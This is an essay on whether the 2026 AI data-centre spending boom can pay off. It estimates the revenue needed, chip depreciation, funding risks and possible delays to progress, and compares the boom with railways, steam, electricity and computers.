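The four large cloud companies plan to spend a little more than $700 billion in 2026. If a $700 billion investment buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors require a 10% annual return, the equipment must bring in about $185 billion a year after running costs. In the first year, $70 billion of this is the investors' return and the other $115 billion repays capital, leaving $585 billion outstanding. The return due in the second year is smaller because it is calculated on that balance, so more of the $185 billion goes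 towards repayment, and the fifth payment clears the debt to investors.

If half of revenue remains after running costs, customers must pay about $370 billion a year for five years to cover this one year of spending. Half may be optimistic, because Anthropic spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first nine months of 2026, and its suppliers had to pay for electricity and staff out of that before recovering the cost of any chips. If only a third of revenue remains, customers must pay about $554 billion a year.

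Other assumptions matter as much:

| Version of the example | Needed per year after running costs | Revenue needed if half remains |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $185 billion | $370 billion |
| Everything lasts three years | $281 billion | $563 billion |
| A quarter of the money buys buildings that last 20 years | $159 billion | $318 billion |
| Receipts fall by 20% a year over five years | $264 billion in the first year | $527 billion in the first year |

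If each new generation of chips lowers the rent that older chips can earn, it is more realistic to assume that receipts will fall over time than that they will stay level. The owner then has to earn most of the money early, so a slow start makes repayment harder than the simple formula implies.

On the basic assumptions, repaying the $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025 would take another $216 billion of revenue a year, bringing the total to about $586 billion. The AI revenue visible in company accounts was about $205 billion a year in autumn 2026, but much of the equipment had only just come into use by then or was not yet in use.

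### How long the chips last

Cutting the life of the equipment from five years to three raises the required revenue by half, so that figure depends heavily on how long a chip generates revenue.

In Sequoia's 2024 essay, Cahn argued that AI chips lose their value quickly and that investors were overestimating what Nvidia's H100s would be worth in three or four years. Nvidia was about to sell the B100, a chip with 2.5 times the H100's performance for 25% more money, which halves the price of a given amount of computing. Anyone renting out H100s would have to compete with that, and Cahn saw little to protect their owners from falling prices. The owner of the only railway between two cities can charge a high price, but computing power is close to a commodity, sold by the hour, and new suppliers keep arriving. Businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, such as airlines, usually end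 up cutting prices until they cover little more than running costs.

Lenders are also exposed, because chips are the collateral for billions of dollars of debt. If Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation made the older Blackwell chips obsolete, that collateral could lose its value quickly. Interesting Engineering described this risk but does not accept the argument, and has published a rebuttal of the hedge fund manager Michael Burry on the subject.

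The argument for longer chip lives is that a chip already paid for is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity, space and upkeep, even if a newer chip could do the work more cheaply. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* reported that the cloud companies are putting up new buildings for AI instead of tearing out existing equipment, and that prices are unusually durable for operators with capacity to sell. Anthropic's accounts also support this argument. In the third quarter of 2026, it used $5 billion of computing capacity obtained through short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than multiyear contracts do, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Older chips should be easy to rent out in a market like that.

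This evidence is thin, though. A chip can run for six years without ever repaying its price if the rent has fallen far enough, and a shortage supports the value of old chips only while it lasts. Scarce electricity could extend or shorten an old chip's useful life. New power supplies can take four years or longer to bring into service, as Bain noted, and that holds back the newer chips that would compete with old ones. But an owner who cannot get more power also has a reason to replace an old chip with one that does more work per kilowatt.

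Depreciation schedules in company accounts cannot establish how much revenue would repay the investment, because each company estimates for itself how long its equipment will last. A company that spreads $700 billion over six years records a cost of $117 billion a year, while one that spreads it over three years records $233 billion a year, though both have spent the same cash. If the first company's chips become worthless after three years, it will have overstated its profits by a total of $350 billion and will have to record that loss all at once.

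### Why spending can outrun receipts when every investment pays

Suppose that each year's spending earns an annual return of exactly 10%, through equal receipts over the following five years. Each dollar then brings in about 26 cents a year. If spending grows by 70% a year, a company that spends $1 this year spent 59 cents last year, 35 cents the year before, and so on. Its spending over the previous five years totals $1.33, which brings in 35 cents this year. The company is spending almost three times what it takes in, even though every investment earns a 10% return.

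The table compares this company with one that gets back 80 cents over five years for every dollar it invests.

| Yearly growth in spending | Receipts as a share of that year's spending, if investments earn 10% | The same share, if investments lose a fifth of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 79% | 48% |
| 10% | 100% | 61% |
| none | 132% | 80% |

An investor whose spending grows faster than its rate of return, here 10%, always spends more than it receives, even if its investments succeed. So the fact that AI companies have not yet earned back their investment doesn't by itself show whether that investment is succeeding.

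The size of the gap is some evidence that the investment will not pay off, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Spending by the four large cloud companies is set to grow by more than 70% in 2026. If half of the $205 billion of annual AI revenue remains after running costs, receipts are about 14% of the year's planned spending, a lower share than for either company in the table at 70% growth. However, the $205 billion is an incomplete count of AI revenue, and some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. Construction time also lowers the share. If equipment starts to earn a year later than in the example, the successful company's receipts fall from 35% of spending to 23%, even if each receipt is large enough to preserve the 10% return.

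The comparison would be much more informative if spending growth slowed. If growth fell from 70% to 20% and stayed there, a successful investor's receipts should climb towards 79% of spending within about five years. According to StrictlyVC's description of a note by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, the large cloud companies all predict a sharp rise in free cash flow in 2028. Free cash flow also rises when a company stops building, so such a rise would be evidence of repayment only if receipts had grown as well.

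### Measurements that could tell success from failure

A chip's hourly rental price is one of the most direct measures of whether the investment is paying off, provided one also knows how many hours the chip is in use. At Goldman's price of $80,500, a Rubin chip with a five-year life has to earn about $21,200 a year after running costs to return 10%. That is about $3.03 an hour if customers rent it 80% of the time, or $4.85 if they rent it 50% of the time. With a three-year life and 80% use, it has to earn $4.62 an hour. Rents that stay above those levels as the chips age would be good evidence that the investment is paying off, and would count against Cahn's fear that competition will push prices down to running costs.

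The little public evidence on prices is mixed. In July 2026 StrictlyVC summarised a report that chip prices were falling as more supply reached the market, yet in the same quarter Anthropic was paying extra for computing power at short notice. These could both be true, because prices can differ by chip type and contract length.

Low utilisation would be an early sign of overbuilding, since owners may leave chips idle before they cut rental prices. JPMorgan's analysts said their biggest fear was a repeat of the telecoms boom, when companies laid optical fibre faster than revenue justified. There was little sign of idle capacity at the start of 2026, when the cloud companies still expected supply to stay very tight all year, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

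Cloud companies could do much to settle the dispute over chip lifetimes by publishing their margins on older equipment, such as what their 2023 chips have earned each year after electricity and maintenance costs. None of the large ones does so, and they disclose little even about their total AI revenue. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble* (2026) criticized Microsoft for giving a run rate for its AI products in one quarter and no figure in the next.

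Price cuts by AI developers can mean that costs have fallen or that competition is forcing developers to give up profit, so they need to be compared with changes in costs. A developer that halves its costs and cuts its price by 30% earns a higher margin on each sale, but one that makes the same price cut with unchanged costs earns much less. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from about 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 15% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable. The company was also buying expensive short-term computing power, so the fall is not clear evidence of a price war.

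## What a shortage of funding would do to AI progress

A company can spend more than it takes in as long as someone else covers the difference. Together, the four large cloud companies barely needed outside funding in the first nine months of 2026, but had almost nothing left for dividends or debt repayments.

If lenders refused them new money, the four companies could still spend about $660 billion a year from current cash flow. That is not far below their plans for 2026, but it is far below the $1.16 trillion that Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend in 2027. Losing access to debt would therefore stop their spending from growing, but most of it could continue. Shareholders might still demand deeper cuts, and some of the cash comes from AI developers that themselves depend on investors.

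The companies have already borrowed part of the money. Hyperscalers now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The investor Bret Jensen, quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending as Fears of Massive Financial Bubble*, put the debt of the four companies and Oracle at more than $1.3 trillion.

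Weaker borrowers are having more trouble. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, told investors in November that it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). On 30 November its banks began selling a loan backed by a contract with Meta, and they expected the loan to get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt. So lenders were still willing to finance data centres if a rich company had promised to pay for them.

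AI developers have the least protection from a funding shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough cash that they do not need to raise more immediately, but they have committed to buying computing power that costs far more than their current revenue.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, reached a record in October 2026. In the middle of that month, a chart of CoreWeave's rising borrowing costs spread on social media, and AI shares fell around the world.

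A much larger fall came on 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections. Voters had also backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*). Its members lost a record $2.9 trillion of market value that day (Euronews, 2026, *Global stock rout deepens as AI data centre fears fuel worst US*). The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth (2026, *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?*).

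About a week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid turmoil over the company's governance. According to Business Standard's *Global stocks fall as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic debut put AI rally*, Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 24% in the month by the close on 16 November, when the S&P 500 stood at 7,416.59 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,509.76. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5.1%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. That week the S&P 500 entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, briefly entered a bear market, a fall of at least 20%.

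Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose 31.5% in a day. The next day they fell 5.9%, and the S&P 500 lost 0.5% even though most of its stocks rose (Associated Press, *Global stocks are mixed as AI shares tumble after a retreat*, 2026). Anthropic's shares, which had touched $115 on their first day of trading, dropped below their offer price of $83. The S&P 500 still ended that week with its biggest gain since April 2025.

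AI shares recovered only briefly. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, Nvidia was down 7.4% and the Nasdaq Composite nearly 2% during trading, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). Huang had also faced hostile questions from US senators the day before. Before trading began on 4 December, Nvidia was already about 37% below its early-October record, according to the German investor article *Nvidia Aktie* (2026).

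AI shares fell partly because investors doubted that the spending would pay off, but an election, a resignation and higher interest rates would have hurt them even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology. In July, they fell when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3, which was good news for anyone who wanted to use AI. Whatever the cause, lower share prices make it harder to raise money, so they matter more to the argument about funding than to the argument about what AI is worth.

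### The IMF's warning

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because companies were funding the boom mainly with equity. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) still said the effect of an AI investment slowdown on financial stability appeared "modest currently". Its Global Financial Stability Report of October 2026 listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks.

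Debt is a large part of the change. The IMF, as quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that free cash flows were "rapidly declining", "leaving debt financing increasingly necessary". Investors in AI shares have borrowed more too. Hedge funds' gross share positions and lending against shares have together grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' output since 2024, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article on the report. When prices fall, lenders can force such investors to sell, as happened in July to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to make large bets on AI.

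The IMF also examined 14 of the circular deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by the IMF's Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), puts the totals at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a developer in such a deal gets into financial trouble, its investors lose money on their shares and loans and lose the promised sales at the same time.

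The IMF did not predict a crash. *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that the IMF noted the core AI companies had been profitable so far, which eases the pressure on their valuations. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the IMF's three risks "by themselves do not necessarily threaten financial stability", though existing weaknesses could amplify them. In the IMF's stress test, which combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets, banks as a whole kept robust capital, but banks holding 22% of global bank assets were weak.

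In the IMF's correction scenario, world output is 0.4% lower by 2028 and investment 1.3% lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. Those losses would hurt, but the world could easily afford AI research if anyone still wanted to fund it.

### How much progress depends on more spending

Developers improve models by training them with more computing power and by using better algorithms (model designs, training methods and choices of data) that get more out of the same computing power. Only adding computing power directly requires ever larger data centres.

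Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, has tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, so algorithms could have made training 1.8 to 5.3 times as efficient each year. The researchers attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to greater computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch, put many different tests on one scale and estimated faster rates that were broadly consistent with the earlier ones.

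Algorithmic progress depends on spending more than even this division suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations from the same period and concluded that most of the efficiency gain came from the transformer, the design behind current language models. They also found that its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing power, so small models benefit much less. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of that R&D spending. A cut in funding would therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well.

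The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth in computing power must slow after 2027, with or without a crash. The spending figures support his argument. If the four cloud companies' capital expenditure kept growing at 2026's rate of about 70% a year, it would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to $6.1 trillion in 2030, or 5% of today's world output, and reach 15% two years later. Developers can make a single training run grow faster than total spending by giving it a larger share of their chips, but they can't do that for long. To sustain the growth, AI would have to earn enough, or raise output enough, to pay for it, and whether it will is disputed.

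Forecasters who extend the recent rate of progress are assuming either very large revenues or faster improvement in algorithms and chips. The Business Times reported that the IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than expected. If so, cheaper methods could cause the value of data centres to crash while making further progress easier to afford.

### What would survive a crash

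A trained model is a file, so it would still exist if its owner went bankrupt. Anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep running it, and a buyer would probably take over the closed ones, since they have paying customers. Prices might also keep falling for a while. Epoch found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. New models and competition produced much of that drop, so prices would fall more slowly if developers stopped releasing models or went out of business.

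Creditors would sell data centres cheaply, which would partly offset the loss of funding. If a research budget fell by 75% while computing became 60% cheaper, the budget would still buy 63% as much computing as before. However, a long slump would use up most of the remaining value of the data centres' chips, which may earn money for only three to six years. Railways and optical fibre, by contrast, outlived the companies that built them by decades.

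Developers would cancel their largest training runs, so they would not find out whether larger models still bring large gains. Research teams would break up. Some of what they know about training at that scale is unpublished, and a new company would have to rediscover it.

AI research has lost much of its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain withdrew most of its support. US military funding shrank soon afterwards. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. But the market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the US military cut its AI spending again. By the usual dating, each slump lasted about six years.

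Research continued on small budgets through the second slump. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network, an ancestor of today's models, to read handwritten postcodes. Leading research would be harder to sustain on small budgets now, because the experiments cost much more. But the field then depended heavily on a few government agencies, whereas AI developers now also earn money from customers.

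The most important difference may be that in both earlier slumps, funders left after the technology had disappointed them. Neural networks did not come to dominate the field until after 2012, long after funding had begun to return. A crash in 2027 caused by interest rates or excessive debt would cut funding for a method that still worked.

### How long the delay might be

A rough calculation can give the length of such an interruption. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold in a year and better algorithms make training three times as efficient, that year's progress is equivalent to a 13.5-fold increase in computing power alone.

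If funding stopped growing for five years, chips would still provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If algorithms also kept improving at their current pace, the two gains together would increase effective computing power 3.9-fold a year. After five years, developers would have about 1/500 of the effective computing power that continued funding growth would have given them, a delay of 2.4 years at the old rate of progress.

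The table repeats the calculation for worse slumps. To allow for Ord's argument, the last column is based on the assumption that computing power would only have doubled each year even without a crash.

| What happens to funding | Delay if computing power would have grown 4.5-fold a year | Delay if it would have doubled each year |
|---|---|---|
| No growth for five years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
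| Falls by 75% and stays there for five years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| The same, and algorithms improve only 1.8-fold a year | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |
| The same as the row above, but for ten years | 7.3 years | 6.0 years |

These figures assume that progress returns to its earlier rate after the slump, which is optimistic if research teams have scattered. They also treat computing power and algorithms as interchangeable, which work by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt. Even so, a delay of about one to four years from a five-year slump would invalidate a forecast of transformative AI by 2030 but barely affect one that allows a few decades.

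A permanent halt to spending growth would be more serious. Capabilities that would take ten years to reach at the 13.5-fold rate would take 19 years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and 31 years if their improvement slowed to 1.8-fold. The longest forecasts might still be credible even then. They would be much harder to defend if investors withdrew because making models larger had stopped improving them, since new funding would not by itself restart progress.

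## How railways, electricity and computers paid off, and for whom

Defenders of AI spending often compare it with earlier booms in railways, electricity and the internet. Many investors in those booms lost money, but the technologies still changed the economy. How strongly this history supports a similar forecast for AI depends on why those investors lost money and how many years passed before productivity rose.

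### British railways in the 1840s

In 1847 British investors put about £44 million into building railways, or 7.3% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), its total economic output. The large cloud companies plan capital expenditure of 2% to 2.5% of US GDP for 2026, so railway investment was about three times as large relative to the economy.

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculated how much revenue investors in the British railway boom were counting on, mostly without realising it. The railways took in about £6 million in 1845, and investors' hopes implied £60 million, about a tenth of GDP, by 1850 or 1852. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

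The official projections for the new railway lines put profit at about 7% of capital, already less than the 10% that shareholders hoped for. Construction then cost about 50% more than planned. Running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below the projections. Together, these errors reduce the 7% return to about 2.5%. Government bonds paid about 3% at the time, with far less risk.

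Railway share prices were lowest at the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in a Yorkshire line had started at £50, risen to £120 and dropped to £20. The losses fell mainly on ordinary shareholders like her. According to Odlyzko, investors in bonds and preference shares, which have first claim on a company's profits, did very well in almost all cases, and so did the owners of lines that bigger companies had bought.

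People kept using the railways while the shares collapsed, and revenue nearly doubled between 1845 and 1849. By 1905 it had reached £109 million, or 6% of GDP. Investors in the 1840s had expected the network to reach 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851. It peaked within that range, at about 24,000 miles, but not until the early 1920s, about 70 years later than they had expected.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the earlier railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. That success contributed to the later disaster. Because shares had crashed and recovered once before, shareholders in the late 1840s told themselves that prices would rebound as soon as construction stopped.

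Odlyzko thinks the fatal mistake was that almost nobody compared the revenue the railways needed with the size of the economy that would have to provide it. AI needs less revenue relative to the economy than the railways did. On the assumptions used earlier, repaying the four large cloud companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 would take $586 billion a year, or half a percent of world output. Bain's higher figure of $2 trillion a year would require AI revenue to grow roughly tenfold, the same multiple that the railway investors were relying on.

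### Fibre-optic networks around 2000

Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States cost roughly $100 billion. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts telecoms companies' total spending on networks in the late 1990s at about $500 billion, without giving a source, and says that only a small single-digit percentage of America's fibre was in use by 2001.

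The companies had built for demand that did not exist. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, it would grow about 310,000-fold in five years. Measurements at the time put the growth closer to a doubling every year, or 32-fold over the same period. A company that planned its network around the first figure would have had almost 10,000 times the capacity it needed.

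WorldCom and Global Crossing, another large network builder, went bankrupt in 2002. Investors who bought the bankrupt networks for a few cents on the dollar made large profits, and the fibre eventually filled with traffic. As with the railways, the gains went to users and the second owners.

### Steam power and the arithmetic of growth

Steam power took longer to spread. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam didn't catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Many mills could still get power more cheaply from a river. The more efficient high-pressure engines needed boilers that manufacturers could not make reliably until the 1840s. A unit of steam power in a Lancashire cotton mill cost £20.40 a year in 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

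Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much all this added to British growth. This method divides growth in output per worker among its sources. The contribution of a technology such as steam has two parts. One is the growth in equipment per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that the equipment earns. The other is the saving to the economy as the technology gets cheaper or better.

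Steam added little to growth for a long time because steam engines earned such a small share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines earned only about 0.1% of that income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of just 0.004 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power grew slightly more slowly, at 3.9% a year, but engines earned 2.2% of income, so their contribution rose to 0.09 points.

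With both parts counted and railways included, steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, at least 80 years after Watt's patent. Crafts did not try to measure spillovers, the gains that firms make by reorganising around a technology or inventing things that depend on it. He thought they were negligible before 1850 and possibly much larger afterwards, so including them could increase steam's estimated effect but would not move it earlier.

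These are small numbers for the technology most closely associated with the industrial revolution. Total factor productivity in Britain grew by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831. The same income-share arithmetic applies to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about a thousandth of world output. If equipment earns a thousandth of income, doubling the amount of it in a year adds only about 0.1 percentage points to that year's growth, unless it also changes how everyone else works.

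James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton did better from steam than the railway shareholders did. They typically charged a third of the value of the coal that their engine saved compared with an older one, and their patent let them enforce the charge until 1800.

### Why electric motors needed new factories

A factory in the 1880s usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and much of the power was lost to friction. A broken shaft stopped a room full of machines, and a broken engine stopped the whole factory. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep everything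 within its reach (History News Network).

Factory owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill benefited from using power from a dam upriver, but its looms still had to stand where the shafts could drive them.

Next, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could switch off a group when nobody needed it, which saved power and limited the damage from a breakdown.

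Factory owners finally gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to line up with a drive shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work and move them when the product changed. Cranes could travel through the space where the belts had been, and factories could spread out on one floor under a lighter roof with windows. Most of the gain came from this new layout, which would not have been possible if owners had only replaced the steam engine with a motor.

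Factories took about four decades to switch to electric power, which they first used around 1883. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. By 1929 the figure was 78%. It made sense for owners to wait, because electricity was expensive until large power stations brought the price down, and a steam-powered factory that still worked was worth keeping. The first industries to benefit were those growing fast enough to need new buildings anyway.

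Output per hour in US manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and then by 72% between 1919 and 1929, according to figures reproduced by Devine. Total factor productivity accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. David found that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing as a whole. Other causes could also have contributed, including the assembly line, which was itself much easier to run with electric motors.

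Investors in electricity had mixed results. Local power companies often had a monopoly and earned steady returns. Samuel Insull built one of the largest groups of these companies in the United States, but it relied on heavy borrowing. When it collapsed in 1932, most of its shareholders lost their investment, although its power stations kept running.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's paper was a reply to Solow. In a longer version, David (1989) noted that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, but warned that the comparison would have many limitations if taken too literally.

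Output per hour in American business grew by 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990 and by 2.43% a year between 1996 and 2001. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated that computers, software and telecoms equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points of that growth in the first period and 1.79 in the second. That increase is enough to account for the whole acceleration. But Crafts, who used these figures for a comparison with steam, pointed out that this kind of accounting doesn't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, because companies would have invested in something else.

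The faster growth lasted about ten years. By the mid-2000s American productivity growth had slowed again, and it stayed slow through the 2010s even as smartphones and fast internet spread.

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, found that computers were contributing 0.68 percentage points to growth even before 1995, more than steam had in any period. They were therefore already doing more for growth than steam ever had when Solow complained about them. Crafts suggested that the puzzle was why people had expected so much.

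| Technology | Investment | Investors | Adoption | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | £44 million in 1847, 7.3% of GDP | return of roughly 2.5% on new lines; lowest share prices in 1849 | 98 miles in 1830; 6,621 in 1850; about 24,000 in the early 1920s | 0.16 points a year in 1830–50; 0.26 in 1850–70 |
| Stationary steam engines, Britain | about 1.5% of all capital in 1830 | no comparable boom or crash | equal to water power in 1830; 90% of power by 1870 | 0.02 points a year in 1800–30; 0.12 in 1850–70 |
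| Electric motors, US factories | spread over four decades | steady returns for many local power companies; heavy losses at Insull's group in 1932 | under 5% of factory power in 1899; 78% in 1929 | about half of the 1920s acceleration in factory productivity |
| Computers, software and telecoms equipment, US | capital earning 3.3% of business income in 1974–90, 6.3% in 1996–2001 | great fortunes for some; Nasdaq down almost 80% by 2002 | microprocessor on sale from 1971; productivity faster from about 1996 | 0.68 points a year in 1974–90; 1.79 in 1996–2001 |
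| Long-distance fibre, US | about $100 billion | WorldCom and Global Crossing bankrupt in 2002 | a few per cent in use in 2001; filled later | included with computers |

### How much of the value innovators keep

In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of an innovation's value goes to the businesses that introduce it. He reasoned that a better method would raise profits by the full saving if producers left their prices unchanged, but would hardly affect profits if competition forced them to pass the saving on through lower prices. He compared productivity growth with profits in American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001.

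The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports that producers initially kept about 7% of the benefit of their innovations. Nordhaus judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. If an innovation were worth $100 million a year to society, its makers would get $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $2.3 million by the sixth, while everyone else continued to benefit. Over the innovation's whole life, with future sums discounted at about 9% a year, the makers' share comes to 2.2%. Nordhaus's revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), also covers individual industries and again found that producers keep only a minuscule fraction of the benefit.

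The estimate explains how low profits and large benefits can go together, but it doesn't mean that innovators usually fail to recover their costs. The 2.2% is profit on top of a normal return on the money invested, so it is no defence of an AI company that never recovers its costs. It is also an average over half a century of very different products, and a company with a strong patent or few competitors can keep much more, as Watt did.

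The estimate is a bigger problem for high share prices. Nordhaus worked through an example in which productivity growth in the "new economy" jumped from 5% to 15% a year in the late 1990s. If the companies had kept 90% of the benefit, that would have justified a rise of about $6 trillion in the value of their shares, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept 2.2%, it would have justified a rise of only about $150 billion, so investors could have been right about the technology and still have paid far too much for the shares.

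### The productivity J-curve

Measurement may explain some of the delay in the statistics, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to retrain people and redesign how they work. That effort has lasting value, but national accounts mostly record it as a cost, not an investment.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $20 million of goods a year. The company takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its operations, and annual output drops to $18 million. Measured output per employee falls by 10%. Those ten employees are building an asset, but the statistics don't count it. When they return to production and output climbs to $23 million, measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the gain because some of that output comes from the earlier redesign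 work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J.

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* argues that growth really is slower while an economy prepares to use a new technology, whereas in the J-curve, part of the slowdown exists only in the statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article written after David's death, applies a simple version of the idea to AI, saying that learning to use it takes time and money that firms would otherwise put into current output.

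Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the hidden investment from stock prices. Investors may value a company at far more than its buildings and machines would cost. If this gap is widest in companies that have bought a lot of computers and software, it may be the value of the reorganisation those companies did to use them. The researchers estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Their method assumes that investors value companies roughly correctly. In a bubble, it would treat inflated share prices as evidence of valuable reorganisation that never took place.

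A J-curve is also hard to recognise from its first half. A company that spends two years reorganising around a useless technology has the same dip in output, but its output never rises above where it started. Low measured productivity in the first years of AI is therefore consistent with the theory but isn't evidence for it. The theory would gain support if early adopters later became more productive than similar firms that had waited.

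### The case for slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast for AI on this history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may matter as much as electricity, and that its economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent methods, such as new ways to train a model. Companies then turn the methods into products that people can rely on. Diffusion comes last, as organisations and laws adapt to the products. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two stages. Before a hospital can adopt a diagnostic system that does well on a test, somebody has to find out how it performs on real patients, train the staff and decide who is responsible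 for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

They are sceptical of claims that AI is already spreading at record speed. Surveys often count a person as a user after a single session in a week or month, which is a poor measure of how much work is done with AI. Factory owners in the 1890s could also have reported rapid adoption of electricity if they had counted electric motors that only turned the old shafts. The Business Times expects organisations to adopt AI in bursts, with long plateaus while they work out how to reorganise.

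Their forecast is consistent with a gain on the scale of electrification, but not with an industrial revolution compressed into 30 years, and even less with explosive growth.

### Technologies that had the money and failed

All these comparisons share a weakness, which is that they cover only technologies that had large effects. The Business Times says of the railway, fibre and dot-com booms that "in every case, the infrastructure went on to transform the economy". That is true, and it is why people remember those booms. A fair test also has to include expensive technologies that never had much effect.

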